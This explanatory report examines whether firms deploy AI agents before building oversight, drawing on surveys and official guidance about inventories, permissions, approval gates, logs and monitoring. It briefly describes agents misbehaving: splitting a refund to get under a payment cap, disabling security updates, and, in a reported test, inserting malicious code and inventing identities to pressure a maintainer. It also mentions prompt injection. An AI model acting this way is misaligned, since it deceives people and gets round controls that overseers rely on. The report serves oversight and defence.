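# Do firms deploy AI agents before building the oversight they need?

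## What is an AI agent at work, and what oversight does it need?

An AI agent is software built on a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that chooses a series of actions and uses tools to carry them out. It might run code, send messages or change records. Firms use agents to write software, answer customers and handle routine office work. Deployment means letting an agent act on live systems, data or customers, rather than testing it in a pilot. Oversight is the set of controls that let a firm see what its agents do, limit their actions, stop them and repair any damage they cause.

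Surveys regularly find firms that use agents in live operations but lack some of these controls. A common interpretation is that firms deploy agents first and build oversight afterwards. Testing this requires clear definitions, because a control can be missing in more than one way and "afterwards" must be measured from a specific date.

### From answering to acting

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Most definitions include some independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a goal that a user sets.

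An AI agent is given a goal and works out the steps to reach it. Suppose a customer tells an online retailer that a £60 kettle arrived cracked. An agent asked to settle the complaint within policy reads the message, looks up the order, compares the customer's photograph with the courier's record, calls the payment system, closes the ticket and writes to the customer. It would take different steps for a different complaint. A chatbot can explain the returns policy and draft a reply, but staff must do the rest. A fixed automation script can act, but only by following rules a programmer wrote, such as refunding the card when the warehouse scans a returned parcel within 30 days. If the customer doesn't send the kettle back, the script does nothing.

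In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a study of how to report security incidents involving agents, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) describe this as a shift from tasks to goals. One input and one output may be enough to explain a failure in an ordinary AI system, but an agent's failure unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory reads, and the agent may change things in the world at any step. They add that none of this is strictly unique to agents, only much more pronounced in them. In practice the difference is one of degree, since most business agents combine fixed rules with some freedom, as IMDA notes. The retailer's agent might follow a set procedure for everything except judging whether the photograph shows damage.

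Tools change what can go wrong because they let an AI system act on a bad answer without a person checking it first. A chatbot that misreads the refund policy gives a wrong answer, but an agent that makes the same mistake can pay the wrong customer, pay one group of customers more readily than another, or send someone's address to a stranger. If the agent misidentifies the order at the start, every later step builds on that mistake. Attackers can also hide instructions for the model in the text of a complaint, which is called prompt injection.

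How much harm an agent can do depends largely on two properties, which IMDA calls action-space and autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent's tools and permissions let it do, so an agent that can only read order records cannot misdirect a payment, however poor its judgement. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides how to proceed without a person.

### The controls, followed through one refund

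The most detailed official list of controls is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five partner agencies, including the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC issued interim advice in August 2026, summarised in Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), but has yet to publish formal guidance. At the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), that consists largely of questions to industry. NIST has since released a summary of the replies and plans to release further resources on a rolling basis, according to the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Official guidance is therefore unfinished,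 although the main controls recur across these documents.

An agent inventory is an up-to-date list of the agents a firm runs, each with a named owner and its access rights. The retailer's entry might name the head of customer service as owner and record that the agent may read orders and refund the original card. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends periodically comparing the list with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key not on the list. Without an inventory, someone in marketing can connect a second agent to the same payment system. This would be an unsanctioned agent, which is one that staff use or build without approval from those responsible for security. When odd refunds appear, nobody knows that there are two agents or which one to check.

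Permissions are the systems, data and actions that an agent's credentials allow it to reach. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its job requires. The refund agent needs order records and a payment function with a cap, but it doesn't need access to payroll. IMDA prefers limits in the tool itself to instructions in the prompt, because a model may fail to follow an instruction, whereas a payment function with a £200 cap will reject every payment above that amount.

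The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical case much like this one to show what loose permissions can lead to. An organisation lets an agent sort support tickets and look up accounts, then adds an outside scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on access decisions made at start-up, which the system should have rechecked for every request, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

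When an action is legitimate but a mistake could do serious harm, a firm sets an approval gate, a point at which an agent must wait for a person or an automated check before it acts. Payments above a set amount are a standard example. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, placed its gates for internal IT requests by asking how severe an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent resets passwords once the user confirms, proposes repairs to failed data connections for an engineer to approve, and never touches security settings. The retailer could similarly let its agent issue small refunds, require approval for large ones, and leave changes to customers' payout details to staff. Without a gate, nobody might notice a £9,000 refund until the accountant sees it at the end of the month. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that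 designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

An audit log is a record complete enough to reconstruct what an agent did, on whose authority and with what result. The retailer's payment ledger is not enough, because it shows that £60 left the account but not whether the agent misread the photograph or obeyed an instruction hidden in the complaint. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that firms keep message histories, execution logs, reads and writes to the agent's memory, and a record of what each agent delegated and to which other agent. The agent must not be able to edit any of it. The log also matters to customers. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from the UK regulators' joint forum, raises the difficulty of contesting an agent's refusal of a refund. Without a log, a retailer cannot tell the customer why the agent refused.

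Monitoring means watching agents as they run, so that the firm notices unwanted actions in time to stop them. If nobody watches the logs, the firm can use them only to work out afterwards what went wrong. For the refund agent, useful alarms would include a burst of payments to one card or repeated calls that a tool rejects. IMDA suggests that minor alarms wait for a scheduled review and serious ones pause the agent until a person has looked. A firm that watches each agent separately can miss problems between them. In one IMDA example, a support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Both agents work as intended, but a customer can be promised a refund and then denied it.

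Incident response is the prepared set of steps for stopping an agent, revoking its access, restoring what it damaged and learning the cause. The NCSC wants firms to be able to halt an agent at once, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model, as Mascellino reports. The retailer needs to decide in advance who may switch the agent off at two in the morning, which keys that person revokes, and how to trace money that has already gone. A firm with no plan may close the chat window and leave the payment key working. Somebody also has to process refunds while the agent is off, and IMDA warns that staff can lose the ability to do by hand what agents have done for them.

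Firms easily forget to retire an agent because nothing visibly breaks if they don't. After a year the retailer buys a better refund agent and stops sending complaints to the old one, whose credentials stay valid until someone revokes them. Anyone who finds those credentials can still issue refunds, and the manager who used to read the alerts has probably moved to other work. IMDA recommends a central system that issues every agent identity and removes those no longer in use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends credentials that expire when the job ends, which protects a firm even if people forget to revoke them.

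### Why ordinary access control fits agents badly

Firms have for decades controlled access to their systems by giving each employee an account with a role that determines what the employee is allowed to do. They may be tempted to give an AI agent its own account or, more simply, to let it work through an employee's login.

Problems start when the agent inherits an employee's access rights. A customer service manager may have the right to refund any sum, edit any record and export the whole customer list. The firm tolerates this because the manager uses little of that access, knows what would look odd and could be fired for misusing it. The agent gets the same rights without those restraints. It may also serve several people with different rights, or start other agents. IMDA points out that current login systems, which typically assume one unique individual, handle such arrangements poorly.

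A person with few access rights can use an agent with broader rights to do things they couldn't do themselves. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. In an example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, someone outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent greater rights than they have. That blocks one kind of escalation, but a manager could still follow the rule and give a refund agent all of their own rights, which is far more than it needs.

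Agents can also repeat a mistake much faster than people can. A clerk who misunderstands the policy might issue a few dozen wrong refunds before a supervisor reads a sample the next morning, while an agent can issue thousands overnight. Requiring a person to approve every refund would give up most of the benefit of using an agent, and it might not catch the errors, since reviewers tire and come to trust a system that is usually right. Automatic limits, such as a cap on each day's total refunds, work better here than more reviewers.

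The hardest problem is that an agent may reach its goal in a way nobody anticipated. Permission lists work well when someone can write down the required steps in advance. Booth and colleagues ask how a firm should set least privilege when it cannot fully predict an agent's actions at deployment, and they leave the question open. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they cause restarts. A refund agent under pressure to close complaints, with a cap of £100 per payment, might settle a £300 claim in three payments, each of which passes the permission check.

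Tests provide some evidence of such behaviour. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026), a briefing from the accountancy body for England and Wales, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw agents try to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invent online identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer caught the attempt. The institute had switched off the usual safeguards and let the agents act freely on the open internet, so the tests are a poor guide to how often a refund agent in an ordinary firm would misbehave. They do suggest that a list of forbidden actions will tend to have gaps.

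### Three readings of the question

The NCSC, quoted by the technology news site DIGIT, says an agent is "not ready for deployment" if a firm cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

The simplest oversight gap is a missing control. For example, a firm might deploy an agent that handles refunds without keeping an audit log of its actions. A survey can detect this gap with a yes-or-no question, provided the person answering knows whether the log exists.

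A firm may also have controls that are too weak for what its agent is allowed to do. Reviewing a sample of the agent's work each week is probably enough if it only drafts refunds for staff to send, but far too slow if it can issue refunds itself. To judge whether controls are adequate, one must know what the agent can do as well as which controls exist, and people will disagree about the standard. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners would confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which arguably excludes a refund agent with unrestricted use of the payment system, whatever its controls.

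Some controls exist only on paper, such as an incident plan that nobody has rehearsed or the retailer's approval gate when the supervisor clicks "approve" on everything. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take, since very few rejections or very quick answers can signal rubber-stamping. But a low rejection rate could equally mean that the agent's proposals are sound. A better check is to include some refunds that should be rejected and see whether anyone stops them.

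### Oversight lag

Oversight lag is the time between an agent's first live use and the day a control it needs is working. Each control has its own lag. If the refund agent goes live on 1 March with a working audit log, the lag for the log is zero. If the firm bought monitoring software in February but the alarms only start to work on 15 April, the lag for monitoring is 45 days. If the firm first completes a successful shutdown drill on 1 September, the lag for incident response is 184 days.

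To measure whether firms deploy agents before building oversight, a study needs the date the agent launched and the date each control began to work. Few studies record these dates. Most surveys ask on a single day whether a firm has a given control. A firm that answers "yes" may have run its agent for half a year without the control, and one that answers "no" may have launched last week or two years ago.

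Even with both dates, someone has to decide when the agent began to need the control. According to IMDA, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, released two coding agents to its own staff in October 2025. It restricted them to low-risk systems and barred connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to software. During that first phase, it began building central logging and monitoring to prepare for wider use. If the lag is counted from October 2025, the central logging was late. GovTech would presumably argue that such restricted agents did not yet need it, and that the lag should be counted from when their powers grew. IMDA does not say when the logging began to work, so the lag cannot be calculated either way.

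## How many firms use agents, and how much do they let them do alone?

The Census Bureau reports that about one US firm in five uses AI of any kind, but its figures do not separate agents from other AI. Industry surveys find agents in half or more of large companies, but many of the systems they count are chatbots. How much freedom firms give real agents is harder to determine, but the best evidence suggests that most teams give them little, largely because they don't trust agents to get long tasks right.

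### Official figures

The Census Bureau surveys a rotating sample of American businesses every two weeks and has asked them about AI since September 2023. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper. In a later Census Bureau release, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, which covers the months to May 2026, the share ranged from 17% to 20% and was 19.8% on 3 May. It was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. About 40% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 14% of retailers.

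In the working paper, 57% of the firms that used AI had it in three business functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing, and 66% used it only to help staff with their tasks. Very little of this use appears to involve agents acting alone, for example by issuing refunds overnight.

A survey of executives gives a far higher number. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta estimated from its November 2025 Survey of Business Uncertainty that 78% of the US labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares this with the Census figure of 18% and examines possible reasons for the gap.

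The Census and Atlanta figures differ partly because the first is a share of firms and the second is a share of workers. Suppose a town has 99 shops with five workers each and one factory with 505. If only the factory uses AI, 1% of the town's firms use it, but about half of its workers have an employer that does. In the US, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, and they are also the heaviest users of AI.

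Allen thinks differences between the samples and the higher use of AI in large firms probably explain a considerable share of the gap. The Census working paper allows a rough check because it also weights its answers by employment, which raises its figure from 18% to 32%. That 14-point increase accounts for only about a quarter of the 60-point gap between the two surveys.

Wording probably explains some of the difference between the surveys. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", so a firm whose staff only drafted emails with ChatGPT could reasonably answer no. The bureau now asks about any business function, but Allen suggests that respondents may still think the question refers to substantial use. The Atlanta survey seems to include much lighter use, since 35% of its respondents said they used AI for no more than an hour a week.

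Who answers the survey also matters. Executives may know more about their firm's use of AI than the person who fills in the Census form, and 10 to 11% of Census respondents said they did not know. But executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, which would push the Atlanta figure up. Allen considers the Census survey the best source for the share of businesses that use AI, and treats the Atlanta figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI.

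None of these surveys gives a separate figure for agents. The older Census question mentioned "virtual agents", but only in a list of examples of AI that also included voice recognition. The figures do set a rough ceiling, because a firm that runs an AI agent is using AI. By the Census Bureau's figures, at most about 20% of American firms, and 37% of those with 250 or more employees, had an agent that the respondent knew about in spring 2026. The Atlanta survey gives a higher ceiling of 54% of the workforce, which is the share working at firms that use language models. Its 78% figure is too broad for this purpose because it includes other kinds of AI.

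This ceiling can miss agents that staff use without the firm's approval. The working paper found that staff used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. It notes that workers sometimes use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it. The most common uses are writing, document analysis and searching for information, so most of this is probably ordinary chatbot use.

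### What companies count as an agent

The industry surveys sample a different population, usually managers at large companies who already work with AI. For *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, the software vendor Sinequa surveyed 740 senior executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, and 51.3% said they had agents in live production.

The claim that 51.3% of large companies run agents is hard to reconcile with the official figures. The Census working paper finds the highest AI use among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, where 50 to 60% use AI of any kind. For the claim to be true, almost every large firm that uses AI would have to run agents, even in these sectors.

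More likely, executives are counting AI assistants and simple chatbots as agents. ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, the full report on the same survey, found that only 13% of those surveyed said they could easily tell an agent from either one. The share falls to 10% under Sinequa's stricter measure, which counts only systems in which several agents work together. That measure is too strict for the question here, because the retailer's refund agent works without other agents and can still send money to the wrong person.

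Results from other surveys also vary with the question. Anthropic, which sells agents, surveyed over 500 technical leaders with the research firm Material (*How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*, 2025). According to the resulting report, *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of organisations use agents for workflows with several stages, and 16% use them for processes that span several teams. A person may still approve each stage of a workflow with several stages, so the 57% figure is weak evidence of autonomy.

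Deloitte, a consultancy, surveyed 501 leaders involved in agent strategy at US-based organisations, which are likely to be ahead of the average firm. Only 15% had several agents working together at scale, many of them on low-risk tasks. Another 43% had deployed agents in more than one function, and 42% had "tested or deployed" them. Because the three shares add up to 100%, the 42% are probably the organisations at the earliest stage, and some of them may have only run tests. *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) reports that KPMG found 62% of large enterprises "deploying" agents. This figure is second-hand, and "deploying" can mean anything from a trial in one team to use across the whole company.

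A June 2026 survey by the trade publication VentureBeat had 101 respondents, all at organisations with at least 100 employees and most with a say in buying AI. *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports that 71% said a quarter or fewer of their deployed "agents" could complete multi-step work on their own. Only 10% said that true agents were the majority of what they ran.

In the survey's next wave, a month later, only 38% of 107 enterprises put the share of true agents at a quarter or less, according to *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026). Companies cannot have rebuilt their systems that fast, and a drop of 33 points is far too big to be chance in samples of this size. Either the two groups of respondents differed or they understood the question differently. VentureBeat's respondents choose to take part, so the mix can easily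 shift from one wave to the next.

The waves agree more closely at the top of the scale, where 10% of respondents in June and 16% in the next wave said true agents were most of what they ran. It seems safe to conclude that many large companies have something they call an agent, but far fewer rely mainly on systems that act over several steps without help.

Counting chatbots as agents can exaggerate the oversight gap, because chatbots need much less oversight. Suppose a firm reports ten agents and no way to stop them in an emergency, but nine of them only draft text for staff to read. The firm has a problem with one agent, and a survey that counts all ten makes the gap look ten times larger.

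### Short tasks and narrow access

The best evidence on how much real agents are allowed to do comes from the people who build them. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues collected 306 responses to an online survey of practitioners and interviewed the teams behind 20 agents between April and November 2025. For their main results, they kept only the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot, some of which served more than a million users a day. Every question was optional, so most of the percentages are based on fewer than 86 answers.

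Sixty respondents said how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. Of these, 68% said ten or fewer, and 47% said fewer than five.

In 16 of the 20 cases described in interviews, developers limited the agent by setting its sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but cannot decide to do something else. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox (an isolated environment with no access to live systems) with strict automated checks on its results.

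Teams also restricted what their agents could reach. One agent investigates faults in live software but cannot change anything, so it writes bug reports for engineers. At another company, the agent recommends a fix and an engineer carries it out. A third team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it, which satisfies IMDA's rule of thumb. Several teams started with their own employees as users, because mistakes there do less harm and someone is around to catch them. Across the survey, 52% of agents mainly served employees and 40% served customers.

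These are choices about what the agent can do and how much it does alone, and they can take the place of other controls. If the retailer's agent can only draft refunds, the firm doesn't need a cap on payments or an alarm for a burst of them. A survey that asked about those two controls would record two gaps, although neither would matter much. Pan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that some firms restrict their agents instead of building elaborate oversight. They asked builders about particular systems they had made, and learned from interviews that the restrictions were deliberate.

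Restricted agents still need some oversight. In the survey, 69% of systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data. An agent that can only read data may still show one customer's address to another, and without an audit log the firm might never find out how.

The ten-step figure is also less reassuring than it sounds. The refund agent needs only six steps to settle the complaint about the cracked kettle and makes the payment at the fourth, so it would finish before reaching a ten-step limit. A step limit keeps an agent from straying during a long task, but it doesn't prevent a harmful action at step four. To prevent that, the firm needs to limit what the agent may do at each step.

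The finding that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation" comes from a question that only 31 people answered, 23 of whom selected human evaluation. Respondents could select several methods, and 52% selected the use of a second language model as a judge. The answers show that human checking is common, but not that it is the main check in each case. They also don't show when it happens. An expert who grades test answers before launch and an engineer who approves each action in live use both count as human evaluation, but only the engineer is an approval gate.

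According to the interviews, people often make the final check on an agent's suggestions in production. Some teams have a model score its confidence in each answer, then send low-scoring answers to experts and check a random sample of the rest. This is a sensible way to use scarce reviewers, provided that answers with low scores are more likely to be wrong.

These teams worried most about whether the agent worked. When asked to rank their challenges, 38% of respondents put core technical performance first, 17% put compliance and user trust first, and 3% put transparency and governance first. Only 29 people answered, so the 3% is one person. In the interviews, teams said they put quality and correctness ahead of security, which they tended to think their agents' narrow design already provided.

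A team whose agent only reads data and reports to an engineer has good reason to focus on accuracy. But this focus also means that teams restrict their agents mostly because they doubt the agents' reliability. As models improve, those doubts will fade, and a team may let its agent make the repairs it used to recommend. The agent will then need approval gates, better logs and a tested way to undo its work. A team that never had to build them will have an oversight lag, even though its original deployment was careful.

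It is uncertain how far the results apply to other firms. Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through their own professional networks, then widened the search. They advertised the survey at events for people who build agents, through an online Berkeley course and on social media. Developers who attend such events probably know more about agents than the average firm's IT department. A company with a badly run agent also has little reason to describe it to researchers. Both effects would make agents look more tightly controlled than they are.

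Six of the 20 interview cases were pilots, and the 86 survey responses mix pilots with production systems. Firms usually give pilots less autonomy, so including them may raise the share of agents with little autonomy. The data also end in November 2025, and models have become much more capable since. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the numbers as evidence of how practitioners approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

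### What users do as they gain experience

In most of those systems the developer decides how much the agent may do, but with coding agents the user often decides. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads and edits files and runs commands for a programmer. By default the user must approve each action, but can switch on automatic approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with its models through their programming interface. New users (fewer than 50 sessions) approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in about 5% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does in response to one instruction), compared with about 9%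 for experienced users.

Anthropic describes this as a gradual build-up of trust, but notes that some users may be changing a default setting to suit the way they like to work. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group. Some users may have given up on the tool after a bad experience with automatic approval in the first week, in which case the figures reflect who stayed as well as how people changed.

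The rise in interruptions could mean that experienced users watch more closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, and stresses that they don't interrupt much more often than beginners. Interruptions should also rise when users stop approving each action, because they can no longer refuse a bad one and have to interrupt it instead. The total amount of human correction may therefore not have risen at all.

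These users have replaced one of the controls described earlier, the approval gate, with another, monitoring. A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that each instruction sets off about ten actions on average. At that rate, a user who approves every action by hand gets about 1,000 chances over 100 turns to stop an action before it happens. A typical experienced user steps in during nine of those turns, after the agent has begun to act.

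This weakens oversight less than it appears to on paper, because people who face a constant stream of approval requests tend to stop reading them. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a security newsletter's commentary on Anthropic's research, puts the approval rate at 93%. A programmer who ignores routine edits but checks the work when a test fails may well catch more mistakes than one who has to approve every edit.

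Whether monitoring is enough depends on the work. It suits most programming, because programmers keep earlier versions of their code and can restore them if the agent makes a mistake. It works less well for refunds, because the money may be gone by the time the retailer's supervisor notices an odd payment. Coding agents are also moving into work that is harder to reverse. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent deploying, configuring or otherwise operating software grew from 14% to 21%.

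Monitoring also requires somebody to be watching. Somebody probably is during a typical turn, since the median turn in the February study lasted about 45 seconds. But *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary of the study, reports that the longest-running turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, and few people watch a screen for that long. Only around one turn in a thousand is one of these long runs, but with so many users there are still many of them.

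The later study covers about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people and gives a better idea of what they hand over. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Claude took about eight actions per instruction when users kept control of those details, and about 16 when they left both the details and most of the planning to Claude.

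People who knew the subject well delegated more. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. This supports the idea that experienced users are choosing a different kind of oversight, because the people who delegate most are also best able to say what they want and recognise a bad result. But Anthropic had Claude rate both the users' expertise and the sessions' success, and Anthropic could not see what happened to the code afterwards.

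Both of Anthropic's studies are limited as evidence about firms because they describe individual users. The later one also leaves out non-interactive use, where a program starts the agent and nobody is there to approve or interrupt its actions. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. It is also where a firm most needs automatic limits.

The systems that Pan and colleagues studied therefore differ from coding agents partly in how their limits are set. A bug-reporting agent with no power to change anything stays limited however busy the engineer is, while an approval prompt that each programmer can switch off protects the firm only while it is left on. A firm that lists "human approval" among its controls for coding agents should know how many of its staff have turned it off.

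### Signs that firms are holding back

Many managers say they are wary of giving agents much freedom. In a survey by the research firm Gartner (2025), 75% of IT leaders were piloting or deploying some form of AI agent, or had already done so, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones. Respondents cited a lack of trust in vendors' security and governance, and doubts about whether their own organisations were ready.

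A Harvard Business Review survey also found that only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own (Lichtenberg, 2025, *HBR: Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents*). Some 43% trusted agents only with routine tasks, 39% confined them to supervised work or processes outside the core business, and 8% did not trust them with business operations at all (Fortune, 2025). Distrust is a reason to hold back, but it isn't proof that firms do. A manager may distrust an agent and deploy it anyway because a competitor has.

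VentureBeat's surveys come closer to measuring what firms do. They cover whether a firm lets agents put changes to code or systems into production without human review when automated tests pass. In June 2026, about two-thirds of enterprises in a survey of 157 respondents either allowed this or were working towards it within a year. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, the figure was 75% in July and 56% in August, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). From July to August, the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

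The 56% includes both firms that let agents make changes without human review and firms that plan to. In August, 32% of firms with autonomous agents already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were building towards it. A fall in the combined figure may therefore mostly reflect firms dropping their plans.

The fall may be smaller than it looks. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them after excluding the 16% that did not deploy autonomous agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points around the 56%. These samples are not random, because each wave drew on a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to answer. Judging by the June result, July may also have been unusually high, although the June figure may include firms without autonomous agents.

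Plumb considered whether a change in the respondents could explain the drop. More of the August group had the final say on buying AI, 53% against 44% in July. But the fall was even steeper among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so Plumb concludes that opinion really did shift within the surveyed organisations. This conclusion is less convincing because the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% in the same surveys. It is hard to believe that more than a quarter of firms adopted the tools in one month. The two groups probably differed in other ways too.

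Among August respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% said that at least one agent or other language-model feature had passed those tests and then failed in front of customers during the past year. Such failures could explain why firms became more cautious, if they did, but VentureBeat did not establish a causal link.

Firms' plans to invest in human review hardly changed, even though twice as many expected to keep people in charge of production changes. When VentureBeat asked which single investment in reliability or evaluation would grow most over the next year, 31% chose human review in July and 30% in August.

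## Which controls do firms with agents have, and which do they lack?

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), published by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT) and the Home Office, has the best sample for this question. It covers how UK organisations protect their computer systems. Between August and December 2025, Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses and weighted the answers to match the country's businesses by size, sector and region. Most other surveys of agent controls cover only large companies, or people who already work with AI or security.

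Among businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices to manage its risks, 38% planned to introduce them within 12 months, and 31% had no plans to.

The question covers all kinds of AI, so a firm that drafts letters with ChatGPT counts the same as one whose agent issues refunds. One small company told the interviewers that its only AI was a tightly restricted website chatbot, and such a company could reasonably do without special practices.

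The security question also went to firms that had not deployed any AI. Among all businesses, 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were in the process of adopting them and 6% were actively considering it, so about a third of the firms asked had not finished adopting any. If a firm has no AI, its lack of AI controls doesn't show that it deployed before building oversight.

A rough calculation avoids this second problem. Businesses with AI security practices made up about 7% of all businesses (24% of 31%). Even if all of them had already adopted AI, they would be only about 35% of adopters. So roughly two-thirds of adopters, and possibly more, did not report any security practices for their AI tools. Many of those tools were probably chatbots rather than agents.

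### How much of the gap is specific to AI?

A firm may lack controls for agents because it lacks security controls in general. The UK survey also covers ordinary security, and its results there differ greatly by firm size.

| Ordinary security measure | All businesses | Medium (50 to 249 staff) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of critical assets | 29% | 59% | 70% |
| Two-factor login | 47% | 79% | 90% |
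| Logging or monitoring | 48% | 80% | 91% |
| Incident management | 32% | 64% | 83% |

About two-thirds of all businesses have no real incident management, so they are unlikely to have a plan for a misbehaving agent. Most British businesses are very small, and for them a missing agent control is usually part of a wider lack of security controls. But if 83% of large businesses can manage an ordinary security incident and far fewer can manage one involving an agent, most of the difference must come from something about agents or from how recently the firms adopted them.

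The 24% figure covers firms of all sizes, so it isn't directly comparable with the last column. But firms that use AI are larger than average (45% of large businesses had adopted AI tools, against 21% overall), and their ordinary security is probably better than average too. At least some of the shortfall is therefore probably specific to AI. The figures for large businesses come from only 155 firms and could be off by several percentage points.

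Some of these measures are also defined broadly. A business counts as logging or monitoring if it uses any security-monitoring tool or watches user activity in any way, so a large business can be among the 91% and still have no audit log for its agents. If the retailer's refund agent works through an employee's login, for example, the firm's existing log would show that employee issuing 400 refunds in a night, but not that an agent did it or why.

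Firms sometimes skip controls on ordinary software too. One medium-sized wholesaler or retailer adopted a new customer database even though an employee pointed out during its introduction that it didn't support multi-factor login.

### Inventory: many firms keep finding agents they didn't know about

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has published two surveys of agent security, each commissioned by a company that sells such security. Token Security commissioned *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), in which 82% of organisations had discovered "shadow AI agents" (roughly what this report calls unsanctioned agents) in the past year. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, 41% had done so more than once.

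In the same survey, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility of agents. At least half of all respondents must be in both this group and the 82%, since the two shares add up to 150%. These respondents look overconfident, although a firm might also be confident because it had recently searched for stray agents, found them and listed them.

The 82% is a poor measure of how many firms lack an agent inventory. A firm has to look for unknown agents to find any, so one that never checks can truthfully report finding none. A firm that found one forgotten script also counts the same as a firm that found fifty agents with access to payments.

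About half of organisations (51%) found the agents in internal automation or scripting environments, 47% on language-model platforms, and 40% in office software with built-in automation. In many of these places, the firm has already approved the underlying product. An employee may therefore create an agent by switching on a new feature, with no purchase for the security team to review.

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, asked directly about agent inventories in a survey for Cequence Security, another vendor. According to TechInformed, EMA surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that 53% had an automated, centralised inventory, 18% kept one by hand and 28% had only partial visibility.

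EMA concludes that 47% cannot reliably list all their agents, but this figure counts every manual inventory as unreliable. That seems too strict for a firm with three agents and a well-kept spreadsheet, though it is probably fair for one where any department can start an agent in an afternoon. If the manual lists are reliable, the share without a usable inventory falls to about 28%.

Ownership looks much worse in the alliance's other survey, commissioned by the agent-security vendor Zenity. Only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The most common answer, given by 34%, was that between 26% and 50% did. This implies that few of these organisations had a complete inventory. The survey ran in September and November 2025, most of a year before EMA published its results, so some of the difference may reflect progress since then.

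Company policy partly explains why agents go unlisted. A survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) found that two-thirds of companies let employees build or deploy agents themselves in some form, but only 60% of those had formal, organisation-wide policies for it. About 27% of all surveyed companies therefore allowed the practice without such a policy. In a later poll of 500 US technology leaders, EY (2026) found that 52% of department-level AI initiatives ran without formal approval or oversight. This figure is weaker evidence about agents because an "initiative" may be a trial of a writing assistant.

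### Permissions: wide access and high confidence

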